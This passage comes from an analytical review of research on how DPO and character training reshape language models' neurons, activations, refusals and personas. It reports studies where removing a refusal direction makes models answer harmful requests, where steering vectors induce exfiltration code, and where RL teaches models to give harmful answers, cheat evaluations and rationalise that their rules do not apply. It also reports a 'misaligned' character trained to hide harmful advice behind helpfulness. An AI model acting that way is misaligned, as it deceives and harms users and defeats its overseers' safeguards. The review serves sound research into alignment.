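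Each neuron needs to change very little. Yang and colleagues also edited the activations of Llama-3.1-8B without DPO training, shifting 55% of its neurons by 1% each in whichever direction reduced toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, but the model's text matched reference sentences less well.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could restore them. The worry is reasonable, but their experiments do not establish that the change is this fragile. A change spread over more than 200,000 neurons might be harder to undo than one that depends on a few.

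### English pairs and seventeen languages

DPO on English text alone can make a model less toxic in many other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models on the English pairs from Lee and colleagues and tested them in 17 languages. The paper describes all six as base models, although Aya-23's developer released it as an instruction-tuned model.

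Each model wrote 25 short continuations of each test prompt. After preference training, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. It fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya-23. The larger models may have improved less because their training updated only a small set of added weights.

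In mGPT, Li and colleagues found 36 toxic neurons that were active on prompts that elicit toxic text. Some of these neurons promote words with related meanings in several languages. Lowering their activations by hand was enough to cut average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, and DPO also lowered their activations in all 17. It is less certain that DPO works mainly through these neurons, because toxic neurons explained little of its effect in the four models that Yang and colleagues studied.

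The reduction was larger in languages whose sentences mGPT represents similarly to their English translations. Romance and Germanic languages benefited most, and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech least. Transfer between languages also seems to depend on the behaviour. Earlier studies that Li and colleagues review found that training a model in one language to refuse malicious requests carries over poorly to others.

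The findings on toxic neurons suggest that DPO's effect is shallow, since the machinery for toxic text remains in the weights and researchers can reactivate it with a small intervention. The findings on languages suggest that the effect is also broad. A shallow change can have a broad effect because pretraining had already built neurons that respond to toxic content in many languages, so a small change in what activates them affects all of those languages. If the model had only learned to avoid certain English words, it would not have become less toxic in Spanish.

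A model can also have a value and keep the ability to act against it. An honest person can still lie, and a model has to represent insults in some form to recognize and avoid them. A value concerns what the model writes by default and under pressure, and the surviving neurons show only what it could write.

### The claim that DPO teaches behaviour but not belief

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO works like a steering vector, pushing the model's activations in one direction while leaving the underlying representations unchanged. On this account, the model learns to behave as if it held the trained values without coming to believe in them.

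Their derivation starts from the last step of text generation. Let h be the final layer's activations after the model has read the text x. Each token y has an output embedding e_y, a list of numbers of the same length, and its score is the dot product ⟨h, e_y⟩. Applying the softmax to these scores gives:

log π(y|x) = ⟨h, e_y⟩ − log Σ_y′ exp⟨h, e_y′⟩

For a preferred token w and a dispreferred token l, the sum is the same and cancels in the subtraction:

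log π(w|x) − log π(l|x) = ⟨h, v⟩,  with v = e_w − e_l

If each answer is a single token, and Δ_ref is the same gap in the reference model, then the DPO loss is −log σ(β(⟨h,v⟩ − Δ_ref)). Its gradient with respect to h is

−β · σ( −β(⟨h,v⟩ − Δ_ref) ) · v

Each training step moves against the gradient and so pushes h along v. Raina and colleagues infer that DPO moves activations in roughly the same direction for every prompt.

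To test this, they ran DPO on the base model Llama 2 7B with β = 1, keeping the token embeddings fixed. The preference pairs came from HH-RLHF and OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. On prompts held out from training, they measured how far h had moved, and averaged these shifts to get a single vector:

v∗ = average over prompts of (h_DPO − h_base)

The shifts for individual prompts mostly had a cosine similarity of between 0.92 and 0.96 with v∗. They also lay almost along a single line (close to rank one), and the second-strongest direction among them was less than a tenth as strong as the first.

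Two further tests changed h directly, without any training:

- **Interpolation.** The researchers added λ·v to the base model's activations, with λ between −1 and 1. As λ rose, a language model judged the answers to be better aligned, and toxicity fell. At high values, the answers drifted away from what the prompt had asked.
- **Inversion.** They subtracted λ·v∗ from the DPO model's activations. Every measure of alignment worsened as λ rose, and around λ = 1 the model behaved almost like the base model again.

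Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO changes behaviour at the edge of the model and leaves its beliefs untouched.

### Problems with the argument

The equation for the gap between two tokens holds for any model with a softmax output, whatever loss trained it. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, build on the same equation and note that it follows directly from the softmax. SFT and pretraining have a very similar gradient. Both minimize −log π(w|x), whose gradient with respect to h is

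−( e_w − Σ_y π(y|x) · e_y )

The pretraining gradient is also a difference between embeddings, yet pretraining teaches a model facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The derivation therefore doesn't show that DPO teaches only behaviour.

The equation also doesn't give a shared direction, because the vector v depends on which two tokens the pair contrasts. For example, the difference between "Yes" and "No" points in a different direction from the difference between a bullet point and "The". Jafari and colleagues add that, for longer answers, the equation holds exactly only where the two answers first diverge. After that point the model is continuing two different texts, so there is no longer a single h.

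The evidence for a common direction therefore comes from the measured cosine similarities, which have a simpler possible explanation. The researchers trained a base model on conversations. Such a model has to learn to reply as an assistant whatever the prompt, and this alone could shift h in a similar way every time. If they took h at the end of the prompt, as their notation suggests, it determines the first token of the answer, where tuned and base models tend to differ most. Comparison with a model trained with SFT on the chosen answers would show whether the shared direction depends on DPO, but the main experiments don't include one.

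A cosine similarity of 0.94 also leaves room for changes that depend on the prompt, because the part of a shift perpendicular to v∗ would still make up about 12% of its squared length. If training had changed how the model weighs honesty against kindness, the effect might well appear in that part, since it would matter for only some prompts.

The inversion test adds little evidence beyond the cosine similarities. With the output embeddings fixed, the model's predictions depend only on h. If every prompt's shift is close to the average shift, subtracting the average puts h back near its starting point and restores the old predictions. This would happen after any training that shifts h consistently, including training that changed the model's beliefs.

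The interpolation test is more informative, but it is unclear which steering vector the researchers added. They define it as a difference between token embeddings in some places and as the average shift in others, and they treat the two definitions as equivalent without showing that they are.

A fixed vector added at the final layer can't produce all of DPO's known effects, because it changes each token's score by the same amount for every prompt. That could make greetings or refusals more common, but correcting a model's arithmetic requires favouring "17" in one problem and "21" in another. Geng and colleagues found that DPO improved an SFT-only model's mathematics, so DPO must sometimes change h in ways that depend on the problem.

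Finally, Raina and colleagues did not measure beliefs. They used ratings by a language model, toxicity, overlap with reference answers, and benchmarks of truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. None of these measures shows whether the DPO model keeps its position when a question is reworded or a user argues against it. Raina and colleagues propose this kind of consistency as a goal for future training methods, but do not report whether DPO had already produced it. Their claim about belief goes well beyond their experiments, which are evidence only of a consistent shift in Llama 2 7B's final activations.

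### Why low rank does not mean shallow

Even if DPO did add a single direction, its effects could be broad. The later layers combine a vector added in a middle layer with the rest of the text, so the same vector can lead to different words in different contexts.

In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) optimized a steering vector for Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a released instruct model, using a single prompt that asks for a web server in Python. With the vector applied, the model tended to continue the program with harmful code, such as code that sends the server's account information to a visitor. Dunefsky then applied four such vectors, each optimized for a different piece of harmful code, while the model answered questions unrelated to programming.

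All four vectors made the answers more harmful on average. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model mentioned surveillance in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, and in none of its answers without steering.

The result has limits. The harmful-code vectors often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky added a second vector to suppress refusals. On its own, this second vector caused far less harm. Most answers remained harmless, and stronger steering made the model talk about hacking specifically rather than behave worse in general. The four vectors also had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.37 with one another, so there was no unique direction for misbehaviour.

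A reader of the post suggested that the effect may spread because training was restricted to one vector, and Dunefsky largely agreed. Ordinary fine-tuning has enough freedom to memorize a narrow behaviour, but a single vector has so little that a general change may be the easiest way to produce the target behaviour. If so, a low-rank change may generalize more widely than a complex one. It would be a small change with large effects, like the one-bit switch in the adviser example.

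However, simple steering vectors do not reliably capture even style, so they are not a general substitute for training. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested vectors for 36 traits of writing style in two released instruct models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Formal tone and bullet points were easy to produce, while rhyme and screenplay format were hard. Many vectors derived from answers to general questions had less effect when the models wrote summaries or emails. Combining several vectors weakened the traits and made the text less coherent.

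Preference training can also produce a shift in the activations that depends on the text, rather than a fixed vector. Jafari and colleagues did this by using the DPO loss to train small sets of weights added to the attention layers of instruct models. On a benchmark that asks models to bring a given concept into their answers, this method outperformed prompting in all six models they tested.

### Knowledge, truth and refusal in base and tuned models

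Another approach is to compare the internal representations of base and tuned models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: the base model, an SFT-only model and the developer's released instruct model.

Tuning hardly changed where Llama models store facts. To locate this storage, researchers gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its activations at one token and layer with those from a true statement. They counted a location as important if the replacement moved the model's answer from false to true. The maps of these locations in base and tuned models had correlations between 0.98 and 1. Activations from a base model also changed the answer when inserted into its tuned version, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that tuning had added new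 representations of facts alongside the old ones.

The direction that separates true statements from false ones also persisted. Probes trained on the base Llama model classified statements from the instruct model's activations about as well as probes trained on the instruct model itself, with differences of less than four percentage points. This result concerns knowledge more than values, so it isn't evidence of how much priority the model gives to honesty.

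Refusal did change. Adding a refusal direction to a model's activations can make it refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction can make it answer harmful ones. Du and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and tried each direction on the instruct model. The table shows how often the model then refused, counting an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't".

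| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT-only model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the instruct model. Adding it to the SFT-only model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it did not reduce refusals of harmful ones.

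The SFT-only model comes from the Tülu project, while Meta tuned the instruct model separately from the same base, so these comparisons don't isolate preference training. Still, the SFT-only model's direction made the instruct model refuse nearly every harmless request, so much of the mechanism behind refusal can evidently arise without preference training.

### Style features in released instruct models

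*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) bears more directly on preference training of aligned models because it started from two released instruct models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into a small number of active features out of many thousands. People can often interpret a feature, for instance as list formatting or flattery. A language model read the features' descriptions and labelled them as style features if they concerned formatting or punctuation, and as alignment features if they concerned concepts such as ethics, safety and honesty. Its labels agreed moderately well with human ones.

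The researchers kept the Gemma models' weights fixed and trained a small adapter that turns features up or down at one layer, depending on the context. They trained it with SimPO on the UltraFeedback dataset. After training, the share of active features related to style rose by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, while the share related to alignment fell by 44% and 54%.

The share of alignment features fell partly because shares must add up to 100%, so a much larger share for style leaves less for everything else. Features related to neither alignment nor style also lost about 35% of their share in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one. Alignment features lost more than that, but the additional loss is much smaller than the headline figures.

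To find out which features mattered for the training objective, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the SimPO loss, where lower is better:

| Model | Before training | Full adapter | Without alignment changes | Without style changes | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 6.99 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 | 5.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 6.09 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 4.10 |

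In the smaller model, switching off the style changes undid 58% of the improvement, compared with 1% for the alignment changes. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%, and switching off both groups undid less than half of the improvement, so most of it came from features that were neither style nor alignment. When the researchers trained a new adapter for the larger model without access to style features, it reached a loss of 2.62, almost as low as before, so using style was the easiest way to reach a low loss but not the only one.

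The adapters also damaged the models badly. The larger model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and it no longer solved any GSM8K problems, whereas a version with ordinary SimPO training solved 77.8%. The adapter had learned to tell chosen answers from rejected ones without learning to write good answers. The study is therefore better evidence about how chosen and rejected answers differ in UltraFeedback than about what ordinary preference training does to a model. It fits the finding that the two often differ in style and seldom in values.

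Ferrao and colleagues also tried fixed steering vectors, which fitted the preferences worse than the adapter. This is further evidence that preference training does not just add one constant vector.

### A direction that controls choices

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for an internal representation of preferences in two post-trained models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. Each model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, and the researchers used the choices to calculate a preference score for each task. They then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations.

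On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe trained on the activations of a separate text-embedding model did worse, so the topic and wording of a task do not fully explain the result.

The direction also affects Gemma's choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, scaled to 6% of the activations' usual size. The probability that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task they added it to. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This steering worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

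The answers that rank high along this direction depend on the character the model is playing. By default, the probe scored harmless answers 4.52 points higher than harmful ones on average. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful answers scored 1.15 points higher than harmless ones. The direction predicted the evil character's preferences less accurately, with a correlation of only 0.24, but predictions based on the default character's preferences would have been worse than chance. The model seems to reuse part of the same representation for different sets of preferences.

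Gilg and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results do not show where the direction or the default preferences came from. A direct test would be to fit the probe to an instruct model, run DPO on pairs that favour one value over another, and check whether the ranking of options along the direction changes. Looking only at the direction would not be enough, because the evil character shows that a model's priorities can reverse while the direction that represents them remains in use.

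## Training a new character into instruct models

Gilg and colleagues made Gemma play an evil character with just a prompt, but such a character lasts only as long as the prompt. Character training tries to build one into the weights. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation in *Open Character Training*. They started from the released instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and used preference pairs designed to differ in character. The results therefore show what DPO can do to an aligned checkpoint when the data are meant to change its character.

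### What developers have disclosed

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, defines character training in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality, values or manner of response. He calls it largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. In his lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, he adds that character training needs no new algorithms. Developers control the wording of their training data, for example by removing stock phrases like "Certainly", and generate synthetic data that shows the manner they want.

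Anthropic's and OpenAI's stated aims go beyond changing how their models word answers. According to Maiya and colleagues, Anthropic encourages traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness through Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, which lists desired behaviours. Neither company has disclosed its full method.

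Anthropic has also published an experiment in training on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored) without demonstrating it. This training could make reward hacking either more or less common. Trained traits can also be hard to confine to one persona. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites an OpenAI report of a quirk that was meant for one persona but appeared throughout a deployed model.

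### From a written character to preference pairs

Each character in the open recipe starts as a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Most of the eleven characters, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones, mainly concern manner. Three are closer to values:

- **Flourishing** tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first.
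- **Loving** offers gentle support and cares about all living beings.
- **Misaligned** hides harmful advice behind apparent helpfulness.

A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen answers. Its system prompt contains the constitution and instructions to express the traits without mentioning them. The student model answers the same prompts without these instructions, and its answers become the rejected ones. The prompts come from the LIMA dataset and a new set that brings out particular traits. Training leaves out the teacher's system prompt, so the student has to learn the character from the answers alone.

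Maiya and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 64, with β set to 0.1 and a batch size of 32, on an average of about 6 million tokens per model and character. They added a per-token KL penalty to the DPO loss, along with an SFT term, weighted at 0.1, that directly raises the probability of the chosen answers. Because of the SFT term, their DPO stage also includes some imitation.

The two answers in a pair also come from different models, so DPO can teach the model GLM's other habits along with the character. Training on answers GLM wrote without a constitution would show how much those habits contribute to the result.

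The second stage is SFT on text that the DPO-trained model writes about itself. The model produces 10,000 reflections, such as a Wikipedia-style biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues hoped this would teach details of the character that go beyond the constitution. But the model again had the constitution in its system prompt while writing, so this stage also reteaches the original traits. It adds about 8 million tokens, which more than doubles the training data. The benefit can't be credited to reflection itself without a control that gives the DPO model the same amount of another kind of further training.

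### Which traits the models choose

Models' descriptions of their own personalities are unreliable, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits models chose to adopt. A system prompt named two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had adopted. From 25,000 judgements, they calculated an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players, for each of about 150 traits.

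Training on the flourishing and loving constitutions made the models less likely to choose traits like arrogance, although the constitutions mostly describe desired behaviour. DPO may be able to suppress such traits because the model already represents them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that in OLMo 3, directions for persona traits form early in pretraining and most of their suppression happens during DPO.

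The three models originally ranked the traits differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After full training on the loving constitution, the correlation rose to 0.87. Character training can thus largely remove the differences that the three developers' tuning had left. But all three models learned from the same teacher, which also served as the judge, and there is no separate result for DPO. Many of the traits, such as "formal", "colloquial" and "enthusiastic", describe manner, so a model can rank them differently without its priorities having changed.

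### Telling a model to drop the role

To test how deep the characters go, Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 prompts. They then used a classifier to predict which of the eleven characters each answer came from. They compared the trained models with two baselines, one given the constitution in a system prompt and one steered through its activations.

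The prompted models often fell back into the usual assistant manner. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained models kept their characters best on average, and the full method did better than DPO alone. This is some evidence against *D-STEER*'s account of DPO as a steering vector, although the vectors in this test came from prompted answers, not from a DPO-trained model.

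This test is a better measure of how persistent a character is than of whether it includes values. One instruction asks the model to respond in the way that "feels most like you", which gives a trained model no reason to change. Others ask for a neutral tone, so a model that stays sarcastic is ignoring a reasonable style request. The classifier may also be recognizing rhymes or apologies. A more informative test would ask for plain, neutral prose and check whether the advice still follows the constitution.

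### What DPO achieved without the second stage

Another test separates the two stages more clearly. The original instruct model answers a question in its usual manner, the user writes "Tell me more", and the trained model continues. The earlier answer pulls the trained model back towards the ordinary assistant. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of each character's cases it finds with the share of its labels that are right. Random guessing among the eleven characters would score about 0.09.

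| Model | DPO alone | DPO and SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

DPO alone had already made the characters easy to recognize, and the second stage added 0.11 to 0.20. The second stage also made the answers more coherent. A judge preferred them to those of the DPO-only models in 75% to 88% of comparisons.

Sample answers from Llama suggest that DPO changed the model's claims and decisions as well as its tone. One user claims that all music produced after the 20th century is objectively bad and asks for help with an essay. The original model offers to help but lists several counterarguments. After DPO with the sycophantic constitution, it calls the idea brilliant and raises no objections. Another user asks how to convince a doctor that an MRI scan is unnecessary. The original model refuses, treating the request as an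 attempt to deceive the doctor. The flourishing model advises the user to discuss any concerns and ask about alternatives. These are only two examples, and the researchers selected them.

Some habits survived DPO and changed only in the second stage, SFT. The original Llama wrote a haiku about snow and moonlight, and the humorous version still wrote about snow after DPO. After SFT, the humorous version compared its thoughts to popcorn.

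### Manner and content

Maiya and colleagues write that character training changes "manner over content". In their first example, a user asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama refuses in one line, and five trained versions also refuse, each in its own voice. The poetic one talks about rivers carving stone, and the sarcastic one asks whether the user wants to be the next Schwarzenegger. The refusal persists, but none of the five constitutions gave the model a reason to comply.

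The misaligned constitution does call for different content, since it favours plausible advice that misleads people. Its effects appear in benchmark scores, here for the full method:

| Model | Character | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 45.9 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Flourishing | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Loving | 45.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Misaligned | 34.1 | 53.9 |
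| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 54.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flourishing | 47.9 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Loving | 47.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Misaligned | 35.6 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Original | 43.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Flourishing | 44.5 | 59.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Loving | 46.6 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Misaligned | 35.8 | 56.8 |

These benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so there is no judge who could mistake tone for substance. All three misaligned models favoured false answers on TruthfulQA more often than the originals did. The training had therefore changed which claims the models preferred, not just their style.

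Only about 12 points of Qwen's 19-point drop on TruthfulQA are specific to the misaligned character, because Qwen also lost about 7 points with the two benevolent characters. Llama's lower MMLU score could mean that it lost knowledge or that it learned to pick wrong answers. Qwen's MMLU score hardly changed, so a general loss of knowledge doesn't easily explain its drop on TruthfulQA. There are no DPO-only scores, but DPO probably contributed, because many of the chosen answers in its data were subtly wrong.

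### When judges mistake irony for malice

*Side Effects of Character Training* tested eleven Qwen 2.5 7B characters on moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should hide its growing abilities from city officials. Other models judged which answer better fitted a given constitution. On average, training raised a model's Elo score on its own constitution by 156 points. The gain was smallest, at 15 points, for the flourishing constitution (which the paper calls "goodness"), perhaps because Qwen's original tuning already covered it. Training on any other character lowered the goodness score.

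The paper also tracked the loving character through training. Much of the gain appeared during DPO, though the final SFT checkpoint scored highest. DPO lowered this model's goodness score, so training on one set of traits affected another.

Surprisingly, the sarcastic model scored higher on misalignment than the misaligned model, gaining 140 points against 115. *Side Effects of Character Training* treats this as a harmful side effect, but the sample judgements suggest that the judges mistook sarcasm for misalignment. Asked about hiding its abilities from officials, the sarcastic model mocked the idea, saying that nothing says "ethical governance" like becoming an autonomous traffic dictator. The judge took this as support for concealment. At least part of the apparent change in values is therefore a change in style.

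A further experiment gave the loving, sarcastic and misaligned models prompts for each of the three characters. Excluding interactions between training and prompt, training explained 95% of the variation in loving scores but only 43% of the variation in misalignment scores. The loving character withstood contrary prompts, whereas a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned training.

It is less clear which training stage these scores reflect. The main text describes the models as the ones Maiya and colleagues released, which had been through both stages, but the appendix calls them DPO checkpoints.

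*Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a replication on a personal blog, also reports substantial improvements. Its 47 training runs covered five characters but put SFT before DPO, so they don't test the original recipe.

### From conversation to decisions

A character learned in chat may not appear elsewhere. The post *character trained models can struggle to generalise* ran the released models as agents that used simulated tools and eventually sent an email. A classifier recognized the characters in chat with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94, but its scores on the emails were 0.29 to 0.55. For models trained with DPO alone, the email scores were 0.18 to 0.26.

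This shows that the writing style transferred poorly, but not that the values did. The experiment did not examine which actions the agents took, and a sarcastic person may write an ordinary work email. A commenter suggested that models might suppress their characters in any email, whether or not they are acting as agents.

The gap between DPO and the full method fits a wider pattern. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that the stronger a persona becomes in its training domain, the more it appears in other domains. After a standard statistical transformation of the rates, the relationship was nearly a straight line, and the same line fit both Qwen and Llama models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along this line.

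Work on larger models comes closer to testing decisions. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to be cautious with money and other resources. The idea is that a misaligned but cautious AI would rather accept a modest payment from people than gamble on rebellion. Their constitutions specify the degree of caution with a utility function for an amount x:

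u(x) = −e^(−αx),  with α = 0.01 per dollar

A gamble X is worth the guaranteed sum that has the same expected utility:

CE(X) = −(1/α) · ln E[e^(−αX)]

For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the average inside the logarithm is 0.5 · e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684, so the flip is worth about $38. A model with this utility takes a guaranteed $40 instead. But it takes a 75% chance of $600, which is worth about $138, over a guaranteed $5, so always choosing the safe option is wrong.

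The method was on-policy distillation. The model writes an answer, a frozen copy with the constitution in its prompt assigns a probability to each token, and training moves the model towards those probabilities. The training prompts were open-ended situations, without the numbered menus of gambles used in the main benchmark. The three baselines, DPO, SFT and a version of SFT with tied options, were trained directly on such menus.

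Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format by hiding the decision in a longer piece of work, requiring a tool call, replacing numbers with words like "likely", or letting the model divide a budget freely. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for the baselines. Without a menu of options, the baselines often reproduced their training template and put the entire budget on the gamble. On the Gemma models, however, the baselines did as well as the character-trained versions or better. The Qwen figures also somewhat overstate the typical result because they come from the best of twelve constitutions.

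A preference that holds across such formats is a value under the working definition, because it guides choices. The trained preference was not perfectly calibrated, and the largest Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble near the point of indifference. All four models also came to favour short-term rewards more. The experiment shows that character training can change the decisions aligned models make, but its DPO baseline used different data, so it does not show how well DPO would work with the same constitutions.

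*ArcANE* (2026) does use DPO at a larger scale. Its 32-billion-parameter model plays characters at a particular point in their development. The rejected answer in each training pair comes from an adjacent phase of the same character's development, so the two answers differ less in general style than in most preference pairs. The trained model beat Qwen3-32B on 1,198 of 1,750 questions. Because judges liked its first-person, present-tense prose, the researchers told Qwen to write that way too. On a sample of 150 questions, Qwen's score fell from 53.8 to 50.0, while the trained model scored 56.7. The writing style therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, though playing an assigned role is different from having a new default character.

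### Whether a trained character survives further training

Even unrelated fine-tuning can weaken the character a developer has given a model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how 24 traits of Qwen3.5-9B shifted when training targeted other traits. The traits tended to move back towards the base model. Each trait's shift correlated with the original difference between the base and tuned models at 0.88, or 0.72 after adjusting for the traits' starting levels. The correlation does not measure the size of the shifts, so it does not show that most of the developer's tuning disappeared.

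Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a harder case, in which later training rewards the opposite behaviour. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a released reasoning model, a constitution of five rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Their method combined synthetic documents, SFT and reinforcement learning, but not DPO.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests in a particular disguise. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so that rule did not cause the delay.

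The character did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One described a makeshift blade as "just a small weapon". The models could still refer to their rules, but the rules no longer determined what they did. Models behaved similarly whether their constitution justified the rules with a deeper value, simply assigned them or gave no reason.

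A second experiment rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. But on short writing tasks with an exploitable scoring rule, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. Some of their character had therefore survived outside the kind of task where training rewarded cheating.

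Earlier studies disagree about whether the effects of character training last. Khursheed and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the effects of training on constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and an OpenAI report that some effects of similar training faded during later training for capabilities. They suggest that a trained character lasts better when later rewards do not directly oppose it, which may explain the disagreement.

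## How training on one value changes others

Each character in the open recipe combines about ten traits, so the results can't show how training one trait affects another. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* ran DPO separately for each of 49 values and measured how far each trained model followed 66 values, most of which its training had not targeted.

### One value at a time

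The 66 values come from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The researchers started from a published list of 211 statements in that document, kept those that a model can follow or violate in a single reply, and removed duplicates. They also dropped the strictest safety rules, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons, because a model would refuse to break them even for an experiment. Some of the remaining statements are values under the working definition, such as telling users uncomfortable truths or being considerate towards third parties. Others are mostly style, such as avoiding padding or a preachy tone.

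For the training data, a Qwen model judged 334,610 pairs of answers from six public preference datasets. A pair had a clear gap on a value if the judge's probability that one answer fitted the value better was at least 0.5 higher than its probability for the other. 82% of the pairs had such a gap on at least one of the 66 values. Bhatia and colleagues had found little gap in two of the same datasets, but they compared only average stances on contested topics.

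The researchers had enough data for 49 values and gave each one 4,000 preference pairs that they used for no other value. However, the preferred answer in a pair can still express several values. For example, an answer that tells a novelist the plot is dull both gives honest feedback and tells an uncomfortable truth, even if the researchers selected it for only one of those values. Some of the measured transfer from one value to another may therefore be direct training on the second value.

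The researchers first fine-tuned four base models (Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 8 and 30 billion) on 19,748 demonstrations, after removing every example relevant to any of the 66 values. DPO therefore did not start from an aligned checkpoint. Each DPO run made one pass through its 4,000 pairs with β at 0.1.

### Measuring transfer

The test consists of 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions. In one scenario, a gardener demands a plain yes or no about pruning roses before a frost. The first action is to give a confident recommendation and say there is no need to consult local experts. The other is presumably to admit that the answer is uncertain. A second model writes the user's message, the trained model replies, and a judge scores how well the reply follows a given value. The value's average score over all scenarios that involve it is called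 *a* and lies between 0 and 1.

The transfer score G compares this average before training (a) and after it (a′):

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the average rises

G = (a′ − a) / a if the average falls

If a model follows a value in 40% of cases before training and 70% after, G is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, so training has closed half of the gap to 100%. A fall from 40% to 20% gives −0.5. A rise from 90% to 95% also gives 0.5, so small changes near either end of the scale can produce large scores.

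Some negative transfer is built into this test because each scenario has only two actions, so a reply that moves towards one value's action moves away from the other's. For example, a model trained to give clear answers will probably score lower on admitting uncertainty, and whether that is harmful depends on the question.

### How far the other values moved

The most detailed figures are for Qwen3-8B after DPO. The middle column ignores whether a value rose or fell.

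| Measure | Trained value, average change | Untrained values, average size of change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.79 |
| Change in the average score | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.70 |

An untrained value thus moved more than half as far as the trained one, either up or down. The largest loss was 79% of a value's original score. Chance explains only a small part of this, because each value appears in about 340 scenarios, so sampling error would typically shift its average by no more than about 0.03.

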